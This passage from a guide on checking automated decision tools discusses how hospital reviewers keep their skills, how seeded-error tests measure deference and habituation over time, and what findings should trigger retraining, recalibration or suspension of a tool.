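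Nuclear regulation requires regular practice as well as testing. To stay active, a US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. Gan and Gan suggest a similar arrangement for people who check automated work, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, periodic tests and a supervised return.

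The hospital's three-page screen already provides some of this, because it records the specialist's rating of each seeded case without the tool on the first page and with it on the third. If the specialist catches an error on the first page but accepts it on the third, that is direct evidence of deference. But a specialist who expects help on the next page may search less carefully, so on a few files the tool's pages should appear only after the specialist has made a final decision.

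### Why a single test can mislead

A reviewer's behaviour on the first day with a tool may differ from the same reviewer's behaviour a year later. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance had dealt with this. They separate several effects, which an invented example can illustrate. Four groups of reviewers take the same seeded test on the same day:

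| Group | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | 60% |
| Uses it for the first time today | 75% |
| Has used it for a year | 55% |
| Has used it for a year, but works without it today | 50% |

The immediate effect of the tool is a gain of 15 points. Habituation, the difference between a year's use and first use, is a loss of 20 points, so the overall effect is a loss of five. The "skilling effect", which compares the two groups working without the tool, is a loss of ten points. A hospital that tested its reviewers only at launch would have seen the 15-point gain but missed the later losses.

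Overall accuracy can rise even as reviewers catch fewer of a tool's errors. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with a tool more often the more they use it, whether or not it is right. If the tool is right 90% of the time and long use raises agreement by 20 points, the share of correct decisions rises by 16 points, but the detection rate falls by 20 points because people also agree with more of the tool's errors. A trial that showed the tool on a random half of each reviewer's cases would also miss half of the 16-point change, because reviewers would only partly develop the habit of agreeing with the tool.

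When a tool's early benefit fades, reviewers may have come to rely on the tool too much or started to ignore it. Missed seeded errors suggest overreliance, and wrongful overrides of sound scores suggest reviewers are ignoring the tool. Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviewing the reviewers. Possible remedies are regular extra training and showing the tool's output only on cases where it helps. If a tool does harm at first and helps later, reviewers should practise on old files before they use it on real ones.

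To measure all these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some reviewers always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it at staggered times. Even a basic version with five periods needs ten reviewers. A smaller organisation can repeat its seeded test at launch, after three months and after a year, using new cases each time. This will not separate habituation from other changes, such as growing experience, but it will show whether detection has fallen sharply.

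### When to retrain, narrow, recalibrate or suspend

The hospital should set its triggers before it sees any results, when nobody yet has a reason to explain them away. These would be a reasonable start:

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 12 or fewer of 30 seeded errors | Reduce the workload if time per case has fallen; otherwise retrain them on the errors they missed |
| The corrected audit estimate exceeds the limit for automatic clearance | Narrow automatic clearance and recheck systems already cleared in the affected class |
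| Auditors confirm most overrides, and most go in the same direction | Recalibrate the tool and test it on new cases |
| A known high-risk file scores low after an update, or nobody can explain a serious false clearance | Suspend the tool and review every case by hand |

The trigger is set at 12 to allow for chance. Reviewers whose true detection rate is still 60% would score that low in only about 2% of tests. But if their rate had fallen to 45%, the trigger would detect the fall only about a third of the time. The hospital can add an earlier warning at 15, which leads to a second test instead of retraining. This warning would detect the same fall about three times in four, but it would also give a false alarm in roughly one test in six.

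Suspending a tool requires a fallback. In *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, the ICO suggests agreeing in advance on what the fallback will be, such as manual review, and how long it will be used while developers repair the system. The hospital could let the specialist suspend the tool at once but require the medical director to decide when to restart it. Purchases would take longer during the suspension, but the delay would be acceptable for most of them.

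Good reviewers do not make a bad tool acceptable. If a tool gets 5% of 1,000 scores wrong and reviewers correct 60% of the errors, 20 wrong scores remain. If it gets 30% wrong, the same reviewers correct 180 scores and leave 120 wrong. The EDPS states that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm should not go into production until its operator has dealt with the risks. It gives no figure for "frequent", and editing a draft assessment is less alarming than repeatedly having to stop dangerous systems from being cleared automatically.

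The waiting-list system is a hard case under this rule. In the earlier estimate, it ranked only 60 of 9,000 patients dangerously low, but the hospital was relying on a nurse to find them. The medical director should decide before launch how many such patients the nurse would have to find in a month for the hospital to return the system to its supplier.
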